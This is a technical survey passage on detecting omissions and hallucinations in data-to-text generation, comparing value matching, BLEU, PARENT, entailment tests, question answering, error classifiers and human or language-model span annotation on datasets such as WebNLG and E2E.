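Nobody can write patterns for every value in WebNLG, whose records cover astronauts, airports, food and much else. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, therefore built a detector that works from the names in the record. It looks for each entity, meaning each subject or object of a triple, including dates and numbers. It ignores the predicates. The detector combines four methods:

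1. An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, proposes mentions. The detector keeps those that correspond to an entity in the record.
2. Approximate string matching compares sequences of words in the text with the entities' names and known synonyms.
3. A coreference program works out what each pronoun refers to. The detector assigns any remaining pronouns to the record's main entity.
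4. A date parser converts dates to a common format, so that different ways of writing a date can match.

If several methods propose overlapping mentions, the detector keeps the one closest in spelling to the entity's name. An entity left without a mention counts as undetected.

The string matching relies on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, usually divided by the length of the longer string. The detector accepts distances up to 0.4, which allows for misspellings but also lets serious distortions through. In the text about Nurhan Atasoy in the previous section, turning "Nurhan Atasoy" into "Guran Ataturk" takes 6 changes in 13 characters, a distance of 0.46, so the detector reported the name as missing. Changing "Superior Achievement" to "Superior Excellence" affects at most 12 of the 36 characters in the award's full name, a distance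 of no more than 0.33, so the wrong award passed. On string distance alone, 1996 would also pass for 1997, since only one of the four characters differs.

Faille and colleagues first evaluated the detector on 25,173 pairs of records and human-written texts in which annotators had marked every mention of an entity. Three-quarters of the mentions it found were correct (precision 0.75), and it found about three-quarters of those the annotators had marked (recall 0.74). A mention counted as correct only if it matched the annotated stretch of text exactly. When small differences were allowed, precision rose to 0.83 and recall to 0.82.

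In their 2024 study of omissions and distortions, Faille and colleagues ran the same detector on texts from a fine-tuned BART model and had annotators check 12,886 of the texts it flagged. Precision was 0.52, so only about half of the entities it reported as omitted really were. Recall was 0.66, so it found about two-thirds of the omissions that the annotators marked. These figures measure how well the detector identifies omissions, which the earlier figures did not, so the lower values do not mean that it had become worse.

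The later precision and recall figures both need some adjustment. The comparison covered only omissions, so when the detector reported a badly misspelt name as missing, this counted as a false alarm and lowered precision, even though the text did contain an error. Recall is probably too high, because the annotators saw only texts that the detector had already flagged, so omissions in the other texts were not counted.

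False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged errors when the generating model is better. Among the flagged texts for records that BART had seen in training, 34% contained a real omission or distortion, compared with 93% for WebNLG's test records and 97% for records from KELM, another dataset. The 2021 paper found the same pattern in a manual check of five competition systems. Of the entities reported as missing, 13% were in fact present for the weakest system, compared with 100% for the strongest, which was rule-based.

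A detector that is good enough to identify poor models may be useless for ranking good ones. Suppose a detector overlooks 2% of the values that a text states correctly and counts them as omissions. If a model omits 200 values in 1,000, the detector adds 16 false omissions to the 200 real ones. If the model omits only 10, the detector adds about 20, and two-thirds of the reported omissions are false.

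### A detector for weather forecasts

Value matching also needs a clear rule about which values the text has to state. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, trained a model to write short weather forecasts in Spanish for Galicia, a region of Spain. Each input table has 96 cells, which give the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night. Each cell holds one of 20 possible values, such as "fog" or "weak showers". Their detector checks whether the text mentions every value in the table and whether the table contains every value mentioned in the text. It matches only exact values, not synonyms.

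The detector reported omissions in 160 of 272 texts, or 59%. In one case, the table contained "high clouds" and the text predicted that "open skies will prevail", which a meteorologist accepted as valid. The meteorologist also reviewed a random selection of the other reported omissions, found many of them admissible, and sometimes preferred the shorter text. Human meteorologists mention only about 2.5 sky conditions per forecast on average, so a forecast is supposed to be selective. The detector treated every value in the table as required content, so its 59% is not an omission rate under the set definition.

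The detector also flagged 46 hallucinations. In 35 cases the text mentioned weather that was missing from the table, and in 11 it put weather from the table in the wrong place. To find the misplaced weather, the researchers linked 48 geographical expressions from the weather agency's style guide to zones on the map. The meteorologist judged 12 of the 46 admissible. One was a mention of hail in a forecast of widespread showers, which can bring hail. It still counts as a hallucination under the set definition because hail was not in the data.

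### False omissions and invisible additions

Value matching counts a value as omitted when the text paraphrases it in words the matcher does not recognise. This is why the script missed "for all the family" and the weather detector missed "open skies". Adding more patterns or synonyms reduces these false omissions, but looser matching also accepts some values that the text does not state. Dušek and Kasner also found patterns in the E2E script that matched phrases they should not have.

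Additions cause the opposite problem, because a tool that searches only for values in the record cannot find them. A tool that searches for all the values in a domain, like the E2E script, can detect an invented mention of French food but not content outside its list of attributes, such as "with full service". In 2021, Faille and colleagues ran the entity linker in reverse to list entities in the text that were absent from the record. It flagged 586 texts from the 2020 systems, and a manual check confirmed 536 of them, a precision of 91%, but nobody measured how many invented entities the linker missed. It is unlikely to find invented names that are not in its knowledge base, or invented qualities such as beauty.

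Value matching also misses wrongly merged facts, like the swapped leaders in the previous section. One system wrote that Liselotte Grschebina, a person, "has a total area of 20769100000". The record gives that number as the area of Israel, so a search for it in the text succeeds. Faille and colleagues examined 41 texts that human judges had given the lowest score for meaning, even though the detector had found more than 90% of the entities. In 25 of them, every entity was present but the meaning was wrong, usually because the text stated the wrong relation between entities.

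Finding these errors requires checking the text's claims as well as the record's values. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares claims with a complete list of facts, while Song and colleagues have a language model mark the errors.

Value matching can overstate omissions relative to hallucinations, because it can count paraphrased values as missing and fail to detect additions. Checking a sample of texts by hand can show whether this has happened. Dušek and colleagues read 100 texts from TGen, trained on the original E2E data, and found 22 missing values and no added or wrong ones, so that model, at least, did omit values more often than it hallucinated them.

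## Scoring by entailment, question answering and overlap with reference texts

Other measures compare the whole generated text with a reference text, the record, or both, instead of searching for individual values. Most produce a score rather than a list of errors, so their usefulness depends on which errors can change the score.

### What BLEU compares

BLEU ignores the record completely. It splits the generated text into n-grams, which are sequences of n words, and calculates the share of them that also occur in the reference text. The version that Mahapatra and Garain use combines the shares for sequences of one to four words:

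BLEU = β × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share for sequences of n words, and β is a penalty for short texts. If the generated text is at least as long as the reference text, β is 1. Otherwise β is exp(1 − |r|/|g|), where |r| and |g| are the lengths of the reference and generated texts.

Suppose the reference text is "The Waterman is a pricey restaurant by the river". Three possible outputs score as follows:

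| Generated text | Content | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The Waterman is a cheap restaurant by the river | Wrong price | 0.60 |
| The Waterman is a restaurant | Omits price and area | 0.32 |
| The Waterman is an expensive restaurant on the riverside | Correct | 0 |

The first text differs from the reference by one word, so its four shares are still 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6. The third shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ and the whole product are zero. Researchers usually add up the matches over an entire test set before applying the formula, which makes zeros rare in published results, but the score still rewards shared wording rather than shared meaning. The penalty β responds to omissions only through the length of the text, so a text that replaced the missing facts with padding would avoid it.

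A flawed reference text makes matters worse. One of the E2E references mentioned earlier places a riverside coffee shop in the city centre. Measured against that reference, a model that repeats the mistake gains matching n-grams, and a model that follows the record loses them. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give an example from WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables about people with sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives Michael Dahlquist's dates, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation (drummer). The reference text calls him a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the band is not in the table. Three candidate texts begin in the same way and differ only in what follows "drummer":

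| After "drummer" | Supported by the table | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead | No | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| (nothing) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false text first because that text shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. Reference texts in WikiBio often contain information that is not in the table. Dhingra and colleagues asked three workers to judge each reference text in a sample, and by majority vote 62% of the texts did.

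### PARENT: overlap with the record as well

The last column of the table shows PARENT, the measure that Dhingra and colleagues designed for this problem. It first assigns each n-gram g a weight w(g), which estimates how likely the n-gram is to be correct given the input table. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the n-gram's words that appear anywhere in the input table, including the attribute names. "Seattle" has a weight of 1, "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, and "band Seattle" has a weight of 0.5.

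For precision, each n-gram in the generated text earns a credit of 1 if it occurs in the reference text, and otherwise a credit of w(g):

precisionₙ = (sum of credits) / (number of n-grams in the generated text)

Recall has two parts. The first asks how much of the reference text the output reproduces, but weights each n-gram by w(g), so that leaving out "Silkworm" costs nothing:

recallₙ(reference) = (sum of w(g) over reference n-grams found in the output) / (sum of w(g) over all reference n-grams)

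The second asks how much of the table the output covers. For each of the K values in the table, it finds the longest sequence of words that the value and the text have in common, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and divides its length by the length of the value:

recall(table) = (1/K) × Σ (length of common sequence / length of value)

PARENT averages precisionₙ and recallₙ(reference) over one to four words, as BLEU does, and then combines the two kinds of recall:

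recall = recall(reference)^(1−λ) × recall(table)^λ

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). The exponent λ sets the table's weight. Dhingra and colleagues set 1 − λ to the reference text's own recall(table), so a reference that covers little of the table gets little weight. λ averages 0.6 in WikiBio and is often 0 in WebNLG, where the reference texts often cover the whole table.

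PARENT therefore credits correct content that the reference omits and measures coverage directly, neither of which BLEU does. Dhingra and colleagues calculated the correlation between PARENT scores and human preferences for texts from 16 models. Correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and negative if the rankings tend to be reversed. The average was 0.84, but it fell to 0.33 without recall(table) and to 0.17 without the weights w(g).

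BLEU's average correlation with human judgements was 0.48. The gap between PARENT and BLEU was largest when the models were of very different kinds, with PARENT at 0.91 and BLEU at 0.55, although this comparison covered only four models. Among 13 settings of a single model, PARENT scored 0.76 and BLEU 0.41, while ROUGE, a related overlap measure, scored −0.59. A developer who chose settings by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse ones. The human judges considered naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness, so these correlations do not measure accuracy alone. PARENT was also much weaker on individual texts. Given two texts for the same table, the better version of PARENT agreed with the human choice 61% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

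The formulas explain some of this weakness. If The Waterman's record has "high" and the reference text has "pricey", then "expensive" and "cheap" both earn zero credit, because neither word appears in the record or the reference. A second version of PARENT learns from training pairs which words tend to accompany which values, which should help with "expensive". It did slightly better than the simple version on WebNLG, where paraphrase is more common. Recall(table) also mishandles yes-or-no attributes. The value of "family-friendly" is "yes", which few descriptions contain, so the attribute counts as missing even when the text says "family-friendly". Swapped facts also go largely unpenalised. A text that exchanges the leaders of Spain and Andalusia still contains every value in the record, and it loses credit only where the new word order breaks up n-grams.

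Dhingra and colleagues give full credit to any n-gram that appears in the reference text, even if the data doesn't support it, because a system is unlikely to invent the band name "Silkworm" independently. This was reasonable for the small networks of 2019, but it is less safe for a large language model, which may have read about the band before fine-tuning.

### The two-way entailment test

An entailment check can work on whole facts instead of words. Earlier sections used the results of Dušek and Kasner, whose test needs no reference text and no training on the task. It relies on RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to compare two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The model gives three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither (neutral). A check passes if entailment has the highest probability. The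 test has four steps:

1. Turn each fact in the record into a sentence with a template, such as "[subject] is a [object]" for the type of venue. If there is no template for an attribute, use "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]".
2. Take the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. If a check fails, the text omits that fact.
3. Join all the facts into one premise and take the generated text as the hypothesis. If this check fails, the text contains something that the facts do not support.
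4. Label the text as correct, as containing an omission, as containing a hallucination, or as containing both.

Dušek and Kasner illustrate this with a record that has two facts: Blue Spice is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
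| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omitted |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Stated |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Something added |

The test correctly reports one omission and one addition. Its confidence score is the lowest of the three entailment probabilities, here 0.04. The contradiction column is less reliable. A text that never mentions pubs does not contradict "Blue Spice is a pub", though the model may have learned that people rarely take children to pubs. These errors don't affect the result here, because the test only checks whether entailment has the highest probability. They would matter if someone used the same model to separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

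A wrong value should fail in both directions. If a text calls The Waterman cheap when the record gives a high price, the text does not entail that price and the record does not entail the text. The resulting label, "omission and hallucination", agrees with the set definition. Swapped leaders should also fail, since the test compares complete statements. The main limitation is that step 3 gives one verdict on the entire text, so the test cannot count or locate additions, although it can count and identify omissions.

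The templates strongly affect the results. Dušek and Kasner ran the test on the 400 TGen texts that experts had labelled, 38 of which had errors. With eight hand-written templates, the test found 36 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 7 correct texts. With only the all-purpose template, it found 37 but wrongly flagged 66. A template can also work for some values and not others. The nationality template, "[subject] was [object]", works for "French" but produces "was United States" for some people.

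On WebNLG, the test agreed with crowd workers on more than 75% of texts. Its true accuracy is probably higher, since Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 disagreements and found the test correct in 42. The workers had tended to mark down accurate texts with poor grammar. The test's confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with the average human rating. Measures that use reference texts had similar correlations on the same data, 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, which also accepts synonyms. Overlap measures can therefore work reasonably well when the references are accurate and the systems vary widely in quality.

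Efimov-Zhang and colleagues later compared the test with human labels for E2E outputs. The test flagged 90% of the texts that people had marked as missing content, and people had marked 68% of the texts it flagged for this. For added content, both figures were about 32%. No other measure in the comparison did better overall on additions, and the low scores may be largely due to unreliable human labels. The annotators' agreement on added content was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

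### Estimating precision and recall

The labels from the two-way test do not distinguish a text with one unsupported claim from a text with five. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, therefore fine-tuned an entailment model to output proportions. The model estimates precision when the record is the premise and the text is the hypothesis, and recall when they are swapped. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

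Training such a model takes many pairs with known scores. Soto Martinez and colleagues made them by keeping each WebNLG text as it was and changing the record, since triples are easier to count than claims in a sentence. If the original record has m triples, the new one has k, and o triples are in both, then:

precision = o / m

recall = o / k

The text "Alice is an American writer" expresses two triples, her nationality and her occupation. Paired with a record that contains only her occupation, it has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Recall was lowered by adding triples from other records or by altering existing ones with plausible replacements, such as another city for a birthplace. Machine translation extended the data to five more languages, for a total of 1.77 million examples.

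In English, the estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.68 for precision and 0.63 for recall. Soto Martinez and colleagues conclude that an entailment model needs fine-tuning for this task, because their unmodified multilingual model did poorly in most tests. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found less of an advantage from fine-tuning in English. On the same human ratings, the original two-way test, with its English model and hand-made templates, scored 0.73 for both precision and recall, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.71 and 0.64. The English data has only 50 texts, so the difference could be due to chance. The case for fine-tuning is stronger in languages such as Welsh and Maltese, where Dušek and Kasner's English model is no help.

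FactSpotter, a classifier trained to decide whether a text states a given fact, estimates only recall. It correlated better with these ratings, at 0.87, but on E2E it recognised only 18% of the texts that people had marked as correct.

### Asking questions

Question answering is another way to compare a record and a text without matching their wording. *Data-QuestEval* (2021) adapts a method developed for summaries. One model generates questions and expected answers from either the record or the text, and a second model answers the questions from the other. The score depends on how well the two sets of answers match.

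The first model might generate the question "Where is The Waterman?" from The Waterman's record, with the answer "riverside". If the text does not mention the area, the second model cannot answer correctly, and recall falls. For precision, the questions come from the text and the answers from the record. A text that mentions a garden might lead to the question "What does The Waterman have?", which the second model cannot answer from the record.

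The method can therefore detect both kinds of error, but only if it generates the right question and the answering model answers it correctly. Soto Martinez and colleagues note that it is slow and can produce questions unrelated to the input. In the E2E comparison by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, it detected only 14% of the texts with missing content and 6% of those with added content, far below the two-way entailment test, which is also simpler.

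### A classifier trained on artificial errors

Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, trained a model to name the error directly. Their generator, DataTuner, produces five candidate texts, and a classifier then moves the accurate ones to the top. The classifier reads a record and a text and chooses one of five labels. Its training examples come from the task's own data, with simple changes to the human-written texts:

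| Label | How the training example is made |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Keep the text unchanged |
| Omission | Delete the shortest sentence |
| Repetition | Copy a sentence to another position |
| Hallucination | Insert a sentence from another text |
| Value error | Replace a value with another value from the same record |

The classifier needs no rules for particular attributes. Harkous and colleagues tested it on texts that two of them had labelled by hand, 120 from each dataset, and compared it with existing rule-based checkers:

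| Dataset | Classifier correct | Rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| Corrected E2E | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| ViGGO | 92.5% | 88.3% |

They deliberately chose many texts on which the two methods disagreed, so neither column shows how accurate the methods are on ordinary output. The rules did worst in the open domain, where they accepted only 41% of WebNLG's human-written texts, partly because people write "UK" for "United Kingdom". The classifier accepted 95%.

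The artificial errors are cruder than many real ones. The training data contains no omissions like dropping "by the riverside" from the middle of a sentence. The value errors always use another value from the same record, so the classifier is never trained on a plausible outside value, such as "cheap" for "high". Its average score on artificial test examples was 97% or 98%, well above its agreement with the hand labels. The classifier also gives each text only one label, even if the text both omits and invents content.

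Efimov-Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap with their newer error-labelling models, which also learn from artificial errors. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was slightly better than the 8-billion version at finding artificial errors, but its overall scores correlated less closely with human ratings (0.70, against 0.90 for the smaller model). High accuracy on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will find the real errors generators make.

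### Ready-made consistency scores

Many studies use existing tools that output a consistency score, usually between 0 and 1. For example, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) uses SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and QAFactEval to compare models of different sizes, and Mahapatra and Garain use BARTScore. UniEval is a further option. When applied to data-to-text generation, these tools take the flattened record as the source. They work as follows:

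| Score | Method | Can an omission lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Estimates how well the source entails each sentence of the text, then averages | No |
| AlignScore | Estimates whether the source contains all the information in each sentence, then averages | No |
| QAFactEval | Generates questions from the text and answers them from the source | No |
| UniEval (consistency) | Asks a language model whether the text is consistent with the source, and uses the probability of "yes" | No |
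| BARTScore (source to text) | Averages the log-probabilities that BART gives to the words of the text after reading the source | No |

All five methods check whether the source supports the generated text, so they don't check for content that the text omits. "The Waterman is a restaurant" should therefore score high on all five, although it omits four of the six values. Omitting a value can still change the score slightly, because any change in the text alters the model's calculations, but nothing in these methods ensures that the score falls.

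An omission can even raise the score. Suppose SummaC gives the two sentences of a text 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the model leaves out the second sentence, the average rises to 0.9. Leaving out improbable words, such as unusual names, also raises BARTScore, which is an average log-probability.

BARTScore and UniEval also have modes that can detect missing content. BARTScore can be run in the opposite direction, to measure how probable the reference text is given the generated text, and UniEval has an "informativeness" question that compares the output with a reference. Both modes depend on the reference text, so they have the problems described above. BARTScore is a log-probability, so its values are negative and have no lower limit. A published BARTScore is hard to interpret unless the study specifies the direction.

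### Agreement with human ratings

Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested 29 measures against human ratings of how correctly a text represents its triples. They used 100 texts from the 2017 WebNLG competition and 100 new ones, about people and cities, that no measure could have seen in training. Unusually, they compared each text with its triples, even for measures like BLEU that normally use a reference text.

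The overlap measures did badly. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.23 on the old texts and 0.40 on the new ones. When the researchers removed special characters to make the triples look more like ordinary text, the correlation on the new texts fell to 0.13. BLEURT, a neural model trained to predict human ratings of text quality, had the highest correlation on the new texts, 0.73. On the old texts, the averaged ratings of three prompted language models had the highest correlation, 0.64.

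Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation in human ratings unexplained. With 100 texts, chance could shift such a figure by about 0.1, so the order of the best measures is uncertain. The raters gave a single mark from 1 to 3, so the study cannot show whether a measure is better at detecting omissions or hallucinations. It did not include PARENT, the two-way entailment test or the ready-made consistency scores.

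Overlap measures that agree with one another do not necessarily agree with people. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) computed several scores for six models on WebNLG. The measures that use reference texts correlated at 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but at only 0.06 to 0.36 with a language model's judgements of faithfulness. Gains in BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE are therefore closer to one result than to three independent ones.

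### When BLEU rises and entailment falls

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Diffusion language models start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers gave one of them, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, 500 records from ToTTo with only the highlighted cells. They varied the number of example records and descriptions in the prompt, and fine-tuned a copy with QLoRA on 5,000 ToTTo pairs. Their entailment score is the average probability that the record entails the text, which corresponds to step 3 of the two-way test.

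| Model | Examples in prompt | BLEU | Entailment | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | – |
| LLaDA | 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 47% |
| LLaDA | 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | – |
| LLaDA with QLoRA | 1 | 24.2 | 0.36 | – |
| LLaDA with QLoRA | 3 | 23.3 | 0.53 | 27% |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.30 | 0% |

Five examples in the prompt nearly doubled LLaDA's BLEU score, but its entailment score fell by a third. Fine-tuning with one example in the prompt produced the best BLEU score in the study, but the entailment score in that setting was far below the original model's 0.62, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

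The human check supports the same conclusion but is much weaker evidence. Merimi and colleagues read 30 texts per model, all generated with three examples in the prompt, so they did not check the setting with the best BLEU score. The shares of 47% and 27% correspond to 14 and 8 texts, a gap that could easily arise by chance. None of GPT-2's 30 texts was faithful, yet its average entailment score was 0.30, so the score cannot be read as the share of faithful texts.

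Some of the reference texts contain facts that the models never received. One record gives the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role Sagar Alias Jacky. The human writer also named the actor, Mohanlal, who is not in the record. With five examples in the prompt, LLaDA and its fine-tuned copy each named a different, wrong actor. BLEU rewards such sentences for closely resembling the reference text, even though the actor's name is invented. As in the pub example, the entailment model detected the error but misjudged its type. It gave both sentences a contradiction probability above 0.999, although the record contains no actor for them to contradict.

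Neither the entailment score nor the human check counted omissions. BLEU may have risen partly because the texts covered more of the highlighted cells. Texts generated without examples may have scored high on entailment partly because they made fewer claims.

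## People and language models as error annotators

Researchers test automatic measures against human judgements, so mistakes in those judgements carry over into the tests. The most detailed judgements come from annotators who mark each error in a text. Language models can now do this far more cheaply, but their annotations often differ from people's on where the errors are, and they are bad at detecting missing content.

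### Checking every fact in a text

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, designed a protocol for texts that are too long and varied for a fixed list of values. They tried it on 21 basketball stories, which three neural systems had generated from game statistics and which averaged 289 words. Three annotators read each story, marked every error and put it in one of six categories:

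| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect number | The story gives a team two losses instead of none |
| Incorrect name | Monday instead of Wednesday (days count as names) |
| Incorrect word | "Out-scored", for a team that scored fewer points |
| Context error | A true statement about a player, placed so that he seems to play for the other team |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average partway through the season |
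| Other | Anything else, as a last resort |

The annotators checked the stories against the real world, not against the systems' input. They therefore did not mark a lucky guess about a team's next opponent as an error, although it is a hallucination under the set definition. The protocol also does not count omissions.

Only four of the 18 crowd workers who tried the qualifying test passed it. Ten made no effort, and another four did not find the required 70% of the known errors. Three of those who passed annotated all the stories. Each story cost $28.80, which covered three payments of $8 and a 20% platform fee, and took about half an hour of a researcher's time.

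The annotators found 418 errors, or about 20 per story. After the researchers corrected annotations that broke the guidelines, agreement on the category of error was 0.79 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, all three annotators agreed on only 237 of the 418 errors (57%). They agreed on 71% of the name errors and 67% of the number errors, but on only 36% of the word errors.

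Most of the disagreement came from oversight. For 103 of the 397 errors with a majority category, two annotators marked the error and the third marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter concluded that the third annotator had usually missed a real error in these cases. One careful annotator working alone would therefore miss about 9% of such errors (103 of 3 × 397 readings). The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes errors that all three overlooked.

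Even annotators who see the same problem may count a different number of errors. Suppose a story credits Lou Williams with the 30 points and 6 rebounds of another player, Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark the name as one error or the numbers as two. Under the protocol, annotators should choose the version with the fewest errors, but they do not always find it. *Generation Challenges* describes a sentence that two annotators corrected with seven changes and a third with nine.

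That competition tested cheaper methods against the protocol on 30 texts with 622 mistakes. The best entry combined software that highlighted suspicious passages with one human annotator. It found 84% of the mistakes, and 88% of those it reported were real. The best fully automatic entry found 69%, and 76% of those it reported were real. None of the automatic entries found any context errors, and all missed the same 84 mistakes. Only 27 of those were simple errors, such as giving one player another's statistics. Finding many of the others required a comparison, as with the claim that one team outscored another 28–28.

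### Marking spans

A span is a continuous stretch of text, such as a word or a phrase. In span annotation, the annotator marks the exact words that are wrong and gives them a label. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, had both people and GPT-4 annotate texts from the open models of the time, and by both counts more than 80% of the texts contained at least one error. Song and colleagues adopted their approach for newer models, with four classes:

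- **Incorrect:** the span contradicts the record (roughly an intrinsic hallucination).
- **Not checkable:** the record does not contain enough information to check the span (roughly an extrinsic hallucination).
- **Misleading:** the span gives a false impression in its context, even if it is literally true.
- **Other:** the span has some other problem, such as repetition.

To see all four classes, suppose a model receives The Waterman's record and writes, "Lovers of Indian food will find The Waterman near Raja Indian Cuisine. It is a cheap restaurant with a garden. It is a restaurant." An annotator might mark these spans:

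| Span | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lovers of Indian food | Misleading | Suggests that The Waterman serves Indian food |
| cheap | Incorrect | The price range is high |
| with a garden | Not checkable | The record does not mention a garden |
| It is a restaurant. | Other | Repeats the previous sentence |

The text also leaves out the riverside location and the fact that the restaurant is family-friendly. No words in the text correspond to these omissions, so even a perfect annotator would mark the same four spans if the record had never contained those two values. Finding omissions takes a second pass, the same value-by-value check of the record as before:

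| Attribute | Record | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | The Waterman | The Waterman | Stated |
| type | restaurant | restaurant | Stated |
| price range | high | cheap | Omitted (wrong value given) |
| area | riverside | – | Omitted |
| family-friendly | yes | – | Omitted |
| near | Raja Indian Cuisine | Raja Indian Cuisine | Stated |

The first pass yields four problems and the second yields three omissions. The wrong price is in both lists, so there are six separate problems. An annotator can also mark omissions as spans by highlighting the missing values in the record instead of the text, but this still requires a second pass.

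Song and colleagues follow the same division. They count marked spans for their main results and check coverage separately on a smaller set of 240 texts, to make sure models with few errors were not simply writing less.

### Language models and missing content

Asking a model whether anything is missing is a poor substitute for that second pass. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical notes that a model writes from consultation transcripts. They paired each accurate note with a faulty copy, which lacked one fact in 293 pairs and had one added or altered fact in 202. They then had a language model score the notes, using eight designs for the judging task.

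The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the accurate note from a copy with added or altered content, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several judgements did not make them usable.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. One version of this method found 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt, found 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. These percentages may not carry over to data-to-text generation, where the record already lists the facts and the model only has to check them against the text. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a judge about each value separately.

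*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine, even when models could compare the original document with the shortened one. Models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, but did worse when there were fewer omissions. The second result is a problem for testing good generators, whose texts may lack only one value. People may not share this weakness, as Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

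### How far models agree with people

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared open and proprietary language models with experts and skilled crowd workers on three tasks, one of which was finding errors in data-to-text output. The models agreed moderately well with the human annotators, and in some settings about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The models also cost much less. Those that reason step by step before answering did better than ordinary instruction-tuned models and gave more valid explanations for their annotations.

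Matching human agreement is a modest achievement if the human annotators agree poorly, and some models fall short of it. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma3 as span annotators for summaries, and none agreed with people as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o marked far too much, often for nonsensical reasons. Its F1 against the human spans was between 0.19 and 0.29 when any overlap counted as a match, and between 0.08 and 0.15 when the error class also had to match.

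Agreement between annotators varies by error class. Three people annotated the 240 texts from Song and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.81 for "incorrect" and 0.87 for "other", where 1 is perfect. For "not checkable" and "misleading" it was much lower and sometimes negative, which means worse than chance. This is a problem for counting hallucinations, because "not checkable" is the class that contains invented details, such as a garden that isn't in the data.

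The main judge in that study, GPT-5.1, ranked the systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.90. A judge can reach such a correlation and still misjudge many individual texts if its mistakes affect all systems about equally. The researchers also used GPT-5.1's annotations to choose which inputs people would check, so the sample may contain too few of the errors that GPT-5.1 misses.

### Missed spans and faulty labels

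Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six datasets in which people had marked hallucinated spans. The benchmark has 6,461 texts from six kinds of task, including 900 data-to-text outputs. These average 182 words, of which about seven are hallucinated. All 900 come from RAGTruth, a dataset that also has a training part, and two of the detectors had trained on it. The F1 scores below measure how well each detector's marked words matched the human annotations on the data-to-text outputs:

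| Detector | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | Fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.65 |
| LettuceDetect | Fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | Prompt only | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini, without reasoning | Prompt only | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA model | Fine-tuned on answers to questions | 0.09 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5-mini mainly by reducing false alarms. Precision rose from 0.27 to 0.51, while recall rose only from 0.58 to 0.64.

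The benchmark also included AlignScore, a ready-made consistency score that judges whole sentences. On the data-to-text outputs, it flagged 43% of the sentences that contained a marked hallucination, but only about a quarter of the sentences it flagged contained one. Huang and Lane suspect that AlignScore was not trained on JSON records and therefore treated supported sentences as unsupported. Studies that give AlignScore a flattened record may have the same problem.

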